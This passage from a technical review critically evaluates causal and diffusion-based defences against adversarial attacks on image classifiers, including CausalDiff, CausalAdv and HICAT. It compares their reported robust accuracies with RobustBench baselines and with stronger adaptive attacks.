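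With a ResNet-18 student and a TRADES-trained teacher on CIFAR-10, the original method reached 83.25% clean accuracy and 51.81% under AutoAttack. Matching the features of both teachers gave 84.02% and 51.89%, so adding the clean teacher improved clean accuracy but barely changed robustness. The original method also uses an attention module to weight the comparisons between teacher and student layers. These weights became uniform early in training, and removing the module did not change clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy slightly, to 51.93%. Takahashi and colleagues did not test the student without the feature-matching term, so their results do not show whether the bottleneck contributes anything beyond copying a robust teacher.

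## Separating content from style with a diffusion model

The bottlenecks described so far compress an image into one representation. CausalDiff learns two, a content vector C and a style vector S, which together must hold enough information to reconstruct the image. Zhang and colleagues, whose tests gave CausalAdv low scores, presented it at NeurIPS in 2024. They reported 83.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without training on any adversarial images. Most of the adversarially trained methods above score between 50% and 56%.

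### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Each training step takes an image x and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

The timestep t sets the amount of noise in the noisy image x_t. At small t the image hardly changes, and at the largest t almost nothing of it remains. A network ε_θ learns to predict the noise from x_t and t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

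The prediction error also measures how plausible an image is. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, use the bound

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2\Big] + \text{constant}$$

where the weights w_t depend on the noise schedule. Lowering the error therefore raises a lower limit on the image's probability under the model. CausalDiff sets every w_t to 1, a common simplification that keeps the error useful as a score but gives up the exact bound.

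### Conditioning on content and style

In CausalDiff, an encoder turns each image into C and S, and the noise-predicting network receives both. If h_t is a layer's feature map after adjustment for the timestep, the layer outputs

$$h = a(S)\cdot h_t + b(C)$$

where a and b are learned linear maps plus a constant. Style rescales the features and content shifts them. A separate classifier predicts the label from C alone.

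This design does not keep content out of S. Scaling a feature to zero removes it from the picture, so S can also affect which object appears. The training loss has to separate the two vectors:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C,S)-\epsilon\|^2 + \gamma L\big(f(C),y\big) + \eta\,\hat I(C;S) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(C,S|x)\,\|\,q(C,S)\big)$$

The first term makes C and S useful for redrawing the image, and the second makes C predict the label. The third penalizes an estimate of the mutual information between C and S. The fourth is the bottleneck penalty from VIB, with a standard Gaussian as q. The weights are α = 1, γ = 0.01, η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01.

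To estimate the mutual information, a helper network r learns to predict C from S:

$$\hat I(C;S) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\log r(C|S) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\log r(C|S)$$

Matched pairs take content and style from the same image, and shuffled pairs combine the content of one image with the style of another. If style helps to predict content, matched pairs score higher. With a perfect helper, the estimate is never below the true mutual information. But a helper that ignores S gives an estimate of zero however dependent the vectors are, so the penalty is unreliable when the helper is inaccurate.

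On CIFAR-10, training runs for 1,440 epochs with the first term alone and then for 560 epochs with all four terms. Training masks C and S in a tenth of cases, so the same network also learns to predict noise without them.

### Checking the causal information bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues derive this loss from the graph that CausalAdv also uses, C → X ← S with C → Y. They want C and S to carry as much information as possible about the image and label together, with a cap on the information about the image. The chain rule for mutual information gives

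$$I(X,Y;C,S) = I(X;C,S) + I(Y;C,S\,|\,X)$$

The last term equals H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C,S). In the graph, the label depends only on content, so the image and the style add nothing about the label once C is known, and H(Y|X,C,S) = H(Y|C). Substituting H(Y|X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y) and H(Y|C) = H(Y) − I(Y;C) gives

$$I(X,Y;C,S) = I(X;C,S) + I(Y;C) - I(X;Y)$$

The training data fix I(X;Y), so only the first two terms matter for training.

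The formula of Zhang and colleagues also includes the term −I(C;S), which they call crucial for separating the content and style vectors. Their appendix derives it as the average of log [p(C)p(S)/p(C,S)]. But the proof has already assumed that content and style are independent, so the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is zero. Without that assumption, p(C,S) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the mutual information and cancels, so the term still contributes nothing.

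A small example confirms this. Let C be a fair coin flip, let S and Y be copies of it, and let X be the pair (C, S). All four information terms in the correct formula are 1 bit, and 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. Subtracting I(C;S), also 1 bit, would wrongly give zero.

The term still affects training, because a learned encoder can produce dependent vectors. It acts as a penalty that pushes C and S towards the independence that the graph assumes. The penalty is a reasonable addition, but it does not follow from maximizing the information in C and S.

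The loss also contains a second penalty on the same dependence. With a standard Gaussian for q, the average of the fourth term over all images splits into

$$I(X;C,S) + I(C;S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(C)\|q(C)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(S)\|q(S)\big)$$

By this calculation, the bottleneck term already penalizes I(C;S), with a weight a thousand times as large as η. An older causal objective, which Zhang and colleagues' loss matches when η = 0, therefore already encourages the separation of content and style, though they argue that it overlooks this separation.

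### Classifying an image

Classification with CausalDiff is itself an optimization, in three stages:

1. Purification changes the image's pixels to make the image more plausible. Each of five steps adds a little noise, measures the prediction error without C and S, and adjusts the pixels to lower it.
2. Causal factor inference starts from the encoder's C and S and adjusts them over ten steps, so that the network predicts the noise in the purified image better.
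3. The classifier predicts the label from the final C.

The hope is that the attacker's perturbation, if any of it survives purification, ends up in S, where the classifier can't see it.

Chen and colleagues introduced purification by maximizing likelihood, and they draw the timestep at random from the whole range. CausalDiff draws it from only the first 50 timesteps, because Zhang and colleagues found that clean and attacked images are easier to tell apart with small amounts of noise. Large amounts of noise can mask the perturbation. The Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) of Chen and colleagues also purifies the image, then measures the prediction error once for each class label and chooses the class with the lowest error. RDC has no content or style vector, so it is the natural non-causal comparison for CausalDiff.

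### The toy study

Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea on 2,000 artificial data points. C and S each have eight random entries, x is a random linear mixture of all sixteen, and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of the entries of C is above its median. Under a 100-step PGD attack that could change each entry of x by up to 6.4, a model with separate content and style vectors had 71.8% accuracy. A similar model with a single combined vector had 61.4%, while an ordinary classifier had already fallen to 0% when the limit was 1.2. Modelling how the data arise therefore improved robustness far more than separating content from style did.

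But the accuracies at 6.4 look too high for any correct classifier. About 95% of the points lie within two standard deviations of the median, and a change in C of length 2 can move them across it. If the mixing weights are standard normal, such a change typically alters an entry of x by about 2 or less. The changed point belongs to the other class, so a model that keeps the original label is wrong. A model that does well on clean data should therefore fail on most points long before the budget reaches 6.4.

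Zhang and colleagues do not give the scale of the mixing weights, and much larger weights would weaken this argument. A weak attack is the likelier explanation. Their toy attacks use step sizes of 2/255 and 0.05, so a hundred steps move an entry by at most 0.8 and 5 respectively. Neither attack could use the full budget without a favourable starting point.

### Results on photographs

The CIFAR-10 test used 512 randomly chosen images and three attacks. Two used AutoAttack, one with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value and the other with a limit of 0.5 on the perturbation's Euclidean length. The third, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. DiffPure, one of the baselines, adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. All figures are percentages.

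| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, Euclidean | StAdv | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 | 47.85 |
| DiffPure | 87.50 | 53.12 | 75.59 | 12.89 | 47.20 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 | 82.38 |
| CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 | 86.39 |

CausalDiff leads RDC by 7.3 points at 8/255. With 512 images, the sampling error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone. RDC also uses a stronger diffusion model, which should give RDC an advantage.

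The average is harder to interpret because StAdv barely affected CausalDiff. The attack lowered accuracy from 90.23% to 89.84%, a difference of two images, and left it unchanged at 91.21% in the version without purification. Either these models resist small shifts almost perfectly or the attack got no useful gradient from them, and the average is the same in either case.

On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff scored 56.25% under one AutoAttack setting with a limit of 8/255, although Zhang and colleagues call it an average in the abstract. RDC scored 53.12%, and the three-point lead is within sampling error if this test also used 512 images. CausalDiff's clean accuracy was only 65.62%, compared with 80.47% for RDC. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to too few training images per class and the weaker diffusion model. On German traffic signs, CausalDiff averaged 82.62% over two AutoAttack settings and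 simulated fog, 4.9 points more than the best adversarially trained network.

### How much the causal split contributes

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method. Without purification, the classifier uses the C and S inferred from the original image. Without causal factor inference, an ordinary classifier labels the purified image. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
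|---|---|---|
| Encoder and classifier only | 91.99 | 0.00 |
| Purification and an ordinary classifier | 83.20 | 74.61 |
| Causal factor inference, no purification | 91.21 | 69.14 |
| Both | 90.23 | 83.01 |

Purification with an ordinary classifier and no causal component scores within about a point of RDC. Adding causal factor inference raises robust accuracy by 8.4 points and clean accuracy by 7.0. Among images classified correctly without an attack, the share still classified correctly under attack rises from 90% with purification alone to 92% with both. Most of the 8.4-point gain may therefore come from classifying purified images better rather than from resisting attacks better.

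The choice of timesteps matters much more than the causal penalty. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original purification method with the same type of diffusion model, it reached 53.32%, 21 points less than their version restricted to the first 50 timesteps. Setting η to zero, which removes the explicit penalty on dependence between C and S, lowered robust accuracy from 69.14% to 65.04%, a difference of 21 of the 512 images. They measured this effect only without purification. Testing the full method with η = 0 would show whether the penalty still helps after purification, and testing a version with one undivided vector, as in the toy study, would show whether separating C from S helps.

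Zhang and colleagues also plotted C and S in two dimensions for 5,000 test images. The content vectors clustered by class, with some overlap between cats, dogs and birds, while the style vectors did not. But the plotted images were only those that CausalDiff had classified correctly, which favours clean clusters. A two-dimensional plot can also hide label information in S, and training a classifier on S alone would test for it directly.

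The jump from 0% to 69.14% through inference also needs explaining. Inference starts at the encoder's output, which AutoAttack can push to the wrong answer for every image. It then takes ten steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, which move C by about 0.0001 times the typical gradient, or a few times more with momentum. Unless the gradients are very large, C ends up almost where it began, and the classifier should make almost the same mistakes. In that case, much of the 69.14% would come from attacks failing to find adversarial perturbations through the optimization. A simple control would be to check how many of the perturbations that fool the encoder also fool the full method.

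The optimization is also slow. CausalDiff takes 4.97 seconds per image on an A6000 graphics card, compared with 2.22 for DiffPure and 0.011 for an ordinary classifier of the same type as the encoder. Without causal factor inference, it takes 0.29 seconds. At the full method's speed, classifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images once, one at a time, would take almost 14 hours, and an attack must run the classifier many times per image. The slow speed makes small test samples understandable, but it discourages other groups from checking the results.

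### What later tests did to diffusion-based defences

Later evaluations of defences of this kind have found much lower accuracies than those first reported. DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured 46.84%. Chen and colleagues measured 44.53%, and *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.83%. These three separate results are within about two points of each other and some 25 points below the original.

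One cause was that earlier tests used approximate gradients, because purification runs a network many times in a row and storing everything needed for an exact gradient takes too much memory. Purification is also random, so a gradient from a single run can mislead the attack. Lee and Kim found PGD with gradients averaged over several runs much stronger than AutoAttack, which left DiffPure at 63.60%. BPDA, which replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple stand-in, left it at 81.45%. GDMP, a similar defence, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under their stronger attack.

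Other researchers tested how much of the remaining robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random noise. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) used the same noise in the attack and the test, and accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. Averaging gradients without fixing the noise lowered it only to 59.3%. They also found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, from a Euclidean distance of about 1.1 to 3.6, which contradicts the intuition that it restores the original image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had likewise concluded that these defences mainly evade attacks through randomness and do little to remove perturbations. In results that *PurSAMERE* (2026) quotes from earlier work, a purifier with fixed noise kept 16.8% accuracy, and one with a deterministic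 denoising process kept 4.98%.

Fixing the noise gives the attacker information a real attacker would lack, so 23.7% is not the accuracy to expect when each image is submitted only once. But an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly needs the random noise to produce a wrong label only once. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu measured both situations in *DiffBreak*, after correcting errors in earlier gradient code. In their worst-case measure, the attack succeeds if any of several purifications of an image leads to a wrong label, while in their majority measure it has to change the most common label. They used ten purifications for DiffPure and GDMP and 128 for MimicDiffusion, a newer defence that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance.

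| Defence | Earlier accuracy | Worst case | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64 | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 7.03 | 16.8 |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.26 | 4.3 | 27.73 |

The worst-case figures are stricter than ordinary robust accuracy, so the majority column is the fairer comparison. Even in that column, MimicDiffusion lost more than 64 points.

CausalDiff's purifier belongs to a different family, which optimizes the image directly, and the evidence on that family is more mixed. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn in *TARO* that attacks which do not differentiate properly through the optimization can make a defence look far more robust than it is. One version of their purifier scored 88.27% under averaged PGD with a simplified gradient, but 71.09% under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole process. Another version, which adds a learned model of adversarial perturbations,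 still scored 87.50% under the second attack. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the stricter one used only 128 images, but the results suggest that some defences in this family may be robust.

Zhang and colleagues' evaluation improves on many earlier ones because it passes gradients through purification, inference and classification together. But they do not mention averaging those gradients over CausalDiff's random noise when running AutoAttack. They did average in a test that used BPDA, where accuracy was 88.48%, higher than the 83.01% under AutoAttack. They report neither a test with fixed noise nor PGD with averaged gradients taken through the whole defence. In Lee and Kim's comparison, PGD with averaged gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy the most, even though it used fewer denoising steps to approximate the gradient.

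Neither Kassis and colleagues nor Wesego and Rooshenas include CausalDiff in their main comparisons, and Lee and Kim's study predates it, so CausalDiff's 83.01% still depends on the attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran themselves. Its 56.25% on CIFAR-100 is also about twice the 24% to 30% that *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports for its own purifiers under 200-step PGD with averaged gradients. The attacks differ, so the gap could reflect a better defence or an easier test. Running the same averaged attack on CausalDiff's public code would distinguish the two.

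## Comparison with well-tuned adversarial training

In the papers' main comparisons, adding a causal term to adversarial training raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack by at most 2.4 points. HICAT's lead over UIAT does reach 3.6 points in an experiment with extra training images. Ordinary training choices, such as when to stop or how many images to train on, can change robust accuracy by more than that. Where a direct comparison is possible, the best adversarially trained models without a causal term are more robust than the causal ones.

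### How much ordinary choices matter

The CausalAdv experiments show the effect of early stopping. Zhang and colleagues' PGD-trained WRN-34-10 reached 53.65% accuracy under 20-step PGD at its best checkpoint and 49.23% at its last. That 4.4-point difference is more than twice what the style head added under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack comparison seems fair on this point. Zhang and colleagues do not say which checkpoint they attacked, but the baseline scored 49.58% under AutoAttack. The last checkpoint could hardly have scored that high, since it reached only 49.23% under the weaker PGD attack, so they evidently used the best one.

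Robust accuracy also depends on weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* recommends a value of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and found that a slightly different value can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. HICAT's experiments used the recommended value, while CausalAdv's used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both the method and its baselines. CausalAdv's comparison is therefore matched, but the shared setting may not be well tuned. This matters because a new loss term that acts as a regularizer can help more when the network has too little regularization.

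Baselines for the same architecture therefore differ widely between papers. The following AutoAttack results are all for a WRN-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images. The last row comes from *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a defence with no causal argument.

| Who trained the baseline | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| The methods' own developers | 44.04 | 53.08 |
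| Zhang and colleagues | 49.58 | 52.46 |
| Liu and colleagues | 51.69 | 53.40 |

CausalAdv-M scored 51.56%, two points above the PGD baseline in its own paper but slightly below the one that Liu and colleagues trained. CausalAdv-T scored 54.09%, and its lead over TRADES shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.7 if the stronger TRADES baseline is used.

Two further techniques act on the weights. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average for testing. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the image:

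$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The perturbation v may change each layer's weights by a small fraction of their size. Training then favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

The public leaderboard RobustBench gives a sense of how much these choices matter. It lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, with results under AutoAttack and any stronger known attack.

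| Change | Robust accuracy before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging, WRN-34-R, extra photographs | 61.56 | 62.54 | 0.98 |
| AWP in place of plain TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 |
| WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 images only | 56.82 | 57.14 | 0.32 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, extra photographs | 62.76 | 65.87 | 3.11 |
| 1 million to 100 million generated images, WRN-28-10 | 60.73 | 63.38 | 2.65 |
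| 100 million to 20 million images from a better generator, WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 67.31 | 3.93 |

The first, third and fourth rows each compare two models from the same paper. The remaining rows compare models from different papers, so other settings changed too. A larger network helped little with only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but it added three points with extra photographs. For generated images, quality seems to matter more than quantity, since 20 million images from a better diffusion model beat 100 million from an older one.

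As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry was a WRN-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the leading results to generated images and to penalties such as the one in TRADES, neither of which needs a causal graph.

The best ImageNet result in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) at ε = 4/255 is 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy, achieved by Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with an add-on called MeanSparse. The 30 ImageNet models in that comparison average 46.69% robust accuracy, about four points more than HICAT's 42.85% with a WRN-28-10. Many of them use larger or newer architectures, so the comparison shows where HICAT stands relative to other models but doesn't isolate the effect of its loss terms.

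Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than undefended ones. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture and found that their clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A causal term that raised clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy would therefore be useful, even if it added no robustness.

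### The causal gains side by side

The next table compares each causal method with the closest available baseline on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack is the strongest attack any of the papers report for these models. The AIR rows show the effect of AIR's adversarial penalty on a weak baseline and of the full method on a strong one.

| Method | Architecture | Extra data | Baseline | Robust accuracy | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
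|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv-M | WRN-34-10 | None | PGD training | 51.56 | +1.98 | −1.39 |
| CausalAdv-T | WRN-34-10 | None | TRADES | 54.09 | +1.63 | −0.13 |
| AIR, linear finetuning | ResNet-18 | None | ACL with the standard penalty | 38.89 | +1.38 | +1.06 |
| AIR, full finetuning | ResNet-18 | None | DynACL | 50.60 | +0.08 | +0.28 |
| DHAT | WRN-28-10 | None | UIAT | 53.10 | +0.93 | +1.01 |
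| HICAT | WRN-28-10 | Possibly, through its mask model | UIAT | 54.56 | +2.39 | +2.98 |
| CausalIB | AlexNet | None | VIB | 28.7 | +10.1 | −0.17 |
| CausalDiff | Diffusion model | None | Purification and an ordinary classifier | 83.01 | +8.40 | +7.03 |

The two large gains come from the methods that do not train on adversarial images. CausalIB starts from a baseline of 18.6%, and the CausalDiff figure is for its whole inference procedure, tested on 512 images. Among the other six rows, the gain is smallest where the baseline had already gone through full adversarial finetuning. AIR adds 1.4 points to a network at 37.5% but only 0.1 points to one at 50.5%.

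Loss terms without a causal argument produce gains of the same size. AdaGAT, for example, trains a small guide network alongside the target network. With u_g for the guide's logits and u_t for the target's, the guide minimizes

$$L\big(f_g(x),y\big)+\|u_t(x')-u_g(x)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\bar u_t(x')-u_g(x)\|$$

The target network trains only on the middle term, which pulls its output on the attacked image towards the guide's output on the natural one. The bar marks a stop-gradient, so the last term updates only the guide and keeps it from getting too far ahead of the target. Without that term, the method is an earlier defence called LBGAT. Adding it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.23% to 53.87% on a WRN-34-10. This gain of 1.64 points is almost the same as the 1.63 that CausalAdv-T gained over TRADES with the same architecture.

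*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports an even larger gain from a module that rescales a network's internal activations. The module raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 4.99 points under a combination of attacks that the paper reports separately from AutoAttack. Gains of one or two points are common across many kinds of new loss terms and modules, so a gain of that size is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

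### Against the best published models

Comparing a model with a matched baseline shows how much a term in the training objective adds under one set of training choices. Comparing the same model with the best published model of its kind shows whether better choices would have achieved as much without the term. Each row below uses the RobustBench entry with the highest robust accuracy for that architecture and type of training data.

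| Architecture and training images | Causal method | Clean | Robust | RobustBench, clean | RobustBench, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 only | AIR | 82.14 | 50.60 | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 only | CausalAdv-T | 84.19 | 54.09 | 85.32 | 58.04 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 only | HICAT | 87.44 | 56.20 | 85.32 | 58.04 |
| ResNet-18, extra photographs | HICAT | 87.96 | 55.18 | 89.02 | 57.67 |
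| WRN-28-10, extra photographs | HICAT | 89.10 | 57.55 | 89.48 | 62.76 |

The leaderboard model in the fourth row is a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. The causal methods trail it by 1.8 to 5.2 points of robust accuracy. HICAT has higher clean accuracy than the top WRN-34-10 entry, but the second-best entry beats HICAT on both measures, with 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy.

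This comparison is somewhat unfair to the causal methods, because each leaderboard figure is the best of many submissions and may combine several improvements. It also does not show whether a causal term would help those stronger models. For instance, CausalAdv's style head could be added to a network trained with AWP, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

A more specific problem is that the HICAT experiments use a lower AWP baseline than the one on RobustBench. For the WRN-34-10, Luo and colleagues list AWP at 53.90% and HICAT at 56.20%, a lead of 2.3 points. RobustBench lists an AWP model with the same architecture and no extra data at 56.17%, which would reduce HICAT's lead to 0.03 points.

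The gap is wider in the experiment with 500,000 extra photographs. Luo and colleagues took this setting from robust self-training, which labels unlabelled photographs with a network's predictions and adds them to adversarial training. HICAT reached 57.55% with a WRN-28-10. RobustBench lists robust self-training without HICAT's terms at 59.53% with the same architecture, about two points higher. AWP with extra data scores 60.04% on the leaderboard but 53.80% in HICAT's comparison. Luo and colleagues trained all methods under one protocol, with 100 epochs for CIFAR-10, which makes the methods comparable with one another but evidently left the baselines far below their best.

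CausalIB gives up little clean accuracy, so it should be compared with adversarially trained models that have similar clean accuracy. Two such models on RobustBench, both trained without extra data, have 91.51% clean and 34.22% robust accuracy, and 92.80% and 29.35%. CausalIB is not far behind, with 91.76% and 28.7%, even though it uses AlexNet, a much weaker architecture than their wide residual networks. CausalIB also avoids the computation needed to run attacks during training, but adversarial training with a fast, single-step attack needs little computation too. A PreActResNet-18 trained this way has 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy.

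CausalDiff's 83.01% is higher than every RobustBench entry, but the leaderboard accepts only classifiers that give deterministic outputs and do not run an optimization for each image. CausalDiff meets neither condition. Its score therefore cannot be compared with the leaderboard's without the kind of stronger evaluation that lowered the scores of other diffusion-based defences.

### HICAT and large synthetic datasets

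Luo and colleagues also compare HICAT with two methods that train on far more generated images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used 100 million images and 2,000 epochs, and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang and colleagues) used 1 million images and 800 epochs. HICAT used up to 200,000 images and 100 epochs. Luo and colleagues conclude that HICAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is within 0.06 points of Gowal's and that its clean accuracy is two to three points higher.

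The robust accuracies they list for the competing methods are well below the ones on RobustBench:

| Method | Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy in the HICAT paper | Robust accuracy on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 62.20 | 66.10 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 61.38 | 63.38 |
| Pang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 60.20 | 63.35 |
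| Pang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 57.52 | 61.04 |
| HICAT | WRN-70-16 | 200,000 | 62.17 | Not listed |
| HICAT | WRN-28-10 | 200,000 | 61.32 | Not listed |

*Auto-ART* (2026) gives the same two RobustBench figures for Gowal's models, taken from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard. Luo and colleagues describe their numbers as reported results under the same AutoAttack protocol and do not explain the difference. Stronger attacks can't explain the difference, because the leaderboard's figures for Gowal's models already include an attack beyond AutoAttack.

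With the published figures, HICAT trails Gowal's models by 3.9 points on the larger network and 2.1 on the smaller one. It trails Pang's larger model by 1.2 points and leads the smaller one by 0.3. However, its clean accuracy is two to three points higher than that of all four models.

Matching Pang's smaller model with a fifth of the generated images would still be a good result, but the causal terms may not explain it. The generator and training schedule also differ, and Luo and colleagues report no result for ordinary adversarial training with the same 200,000 images. They do report baselines for 50,000 images, where HICAT reaches 58.11% on a WRN-28-10 and UIAT 54.59%. But those baselines include the seven methods that all gain exactly 2.50 points when the larger network replaces a ResNet-18, the same pattern as in DHAT's supplement.

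It is also unclear how HICAT would perform with more data. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 images added 1.4 points on the WRN-28-10 but only 0.5 on the WRN-70-16. At 200,000 images, the larger network was just 0.9 points more robust than the smaller one, whereas for Gowal's and Pang's models the difference was 2.3 to 2.7 points. The short training schedule may be limiting the larger network's robustness. If so, HICAT would need longer training to benefit from more images, which would reduce its savings.

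### Why AutoAttack is not enough

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The developers of these defences had already tried to test them adaptively, but their attacks usually did not target the defence's real weakness. Among other things, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues recommend using a consistent loss, which is higher for images closer to being misclassified.

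CausalAdv's adaptive attack breaks this rule because it maximizes the style head's loss along with the main classifier's. Suppose there are two classes, so the main classifier is wrong once its cross-entropy exceeds log 2, or 0.693. The attack compares two perturbations:

| Perturbation | Main classifier's loss | Style head's loss | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | Wrong |
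| B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Right |

The attack selects B, although only A changes the prediction. An attack on the main classifier alone would have selected A. Adding a defence's training terms to the attack's loss therefore does not make the attack usefully adaptive. MIMIR's adaptive attack has the same weakness.

Several models on the RobustBench leaderboard scored lower under attacks stronger than AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites such tests so that new defences do not become adapted to AutoAttack alone.

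| Addition to a robust network | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block, WRN-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's features. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to add 1.6 points to the leaderboard's top model, about as much as CausalAdv-T adds to TRADES. An attack that replaced MeanSparse's gradient with a simpler one turned this gain into a loss of 0.6 points. The Neural ODE block, which passes features through a differential equation, failed an even simpler test. Perturbations made for the network without the block fooled the network with it on images where AutoAttack had not, which lowered its accuracy by seven points.

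Such a reversal is less likely for CausalAdv, AIR, DHAT and HICAT because their extra components are absent at test time. Training can still produce misleading gradients, as it did with logit pairing, so it would be worthwhile to generate perturbations on the matched baseline and test them on the network trained with the causal term. This transfer test would take little extra compute.

Luo and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between architectures. HICAT's WRN-28-10 had 61.12% accuracy on AutoAttack images made on a VGG-16, compared with 54.56% under a direct attack, so there is no sign of gradient masking. But the transfer table has the same kind of irregularity as HICAT's main results. It covers six attacks on each pair of architectures, and for three of the pairs, UIAT leads MART by exactly 1.80 points in 16 of the 18 comparisons and by 1.90 in the other two.

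Testing with adaptive attacks matters more for CausalIB and CausalDiff, because both use random noise at test time and CausalDiff also optimizes its input. The bottleneck networks that Korshunova's group re-evaluated looked robust only under weaker attacks.

### What a fair test needs

The baseline should get as many trial runs as the new method. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of λ_S for CausalAdv, and used 1.0 for CausalAdv-M on CIFAR-10 but 0.5 on CIFAR-100. They report no similar search over the weight in TRADES. Picking the best of five runs inflates a result even if the setting makes no difference. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of five is on average 0.23 points above the mean, which is a small part of CausalAdv's gain. The larger concern is that tuning the baseline might find real improvements, as the spread in published PGD baselines suggests.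 Both searches should use held-out training images rather than the test set.

Zhang and colleagues trained CausalAdv five times and report standard deviations of about 0.2 points for the ResNet-18 under PGD, but none for the baselines or the AutoAttack results. Xu's group repeated AIR's finetuning three times but not its pretraining. Luo and colleagues report each of HICAT's main results as a single number, without a standard deviation.

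Random variation is nevertheless not the main threat to a two-point gain. If two methods each have five runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference between their means is 0.2 × √(2/5), or 0.13 points. The choice of test images adds some uncertainty. If b images are classified correctly under attack only by the first network and c only by the second, then for n test images

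$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

With n = 10,000, b = 600 and c = 400, the difference is 2 points, with a standard error of 0.32 points. Running more seeds would make the estimate of such a gain more precise, but it would not show whether the baseline had the wrong weight decay.

**Strong attacks.** All the causal methods in the table above have AutoAttack results, though CausalDiff was tested on only 512 images. The adaptive attacks provide much weaker evidence. CausalAdv's adaptive attack used an inconsistent loss, CausalIB's barely affected even an undefended network, and DHAT and HICAT have none. CausalDiff's evaluation is the closest to a proper adaptive attack, but it doesn't include full-gradient PGD averaged over the random noise.

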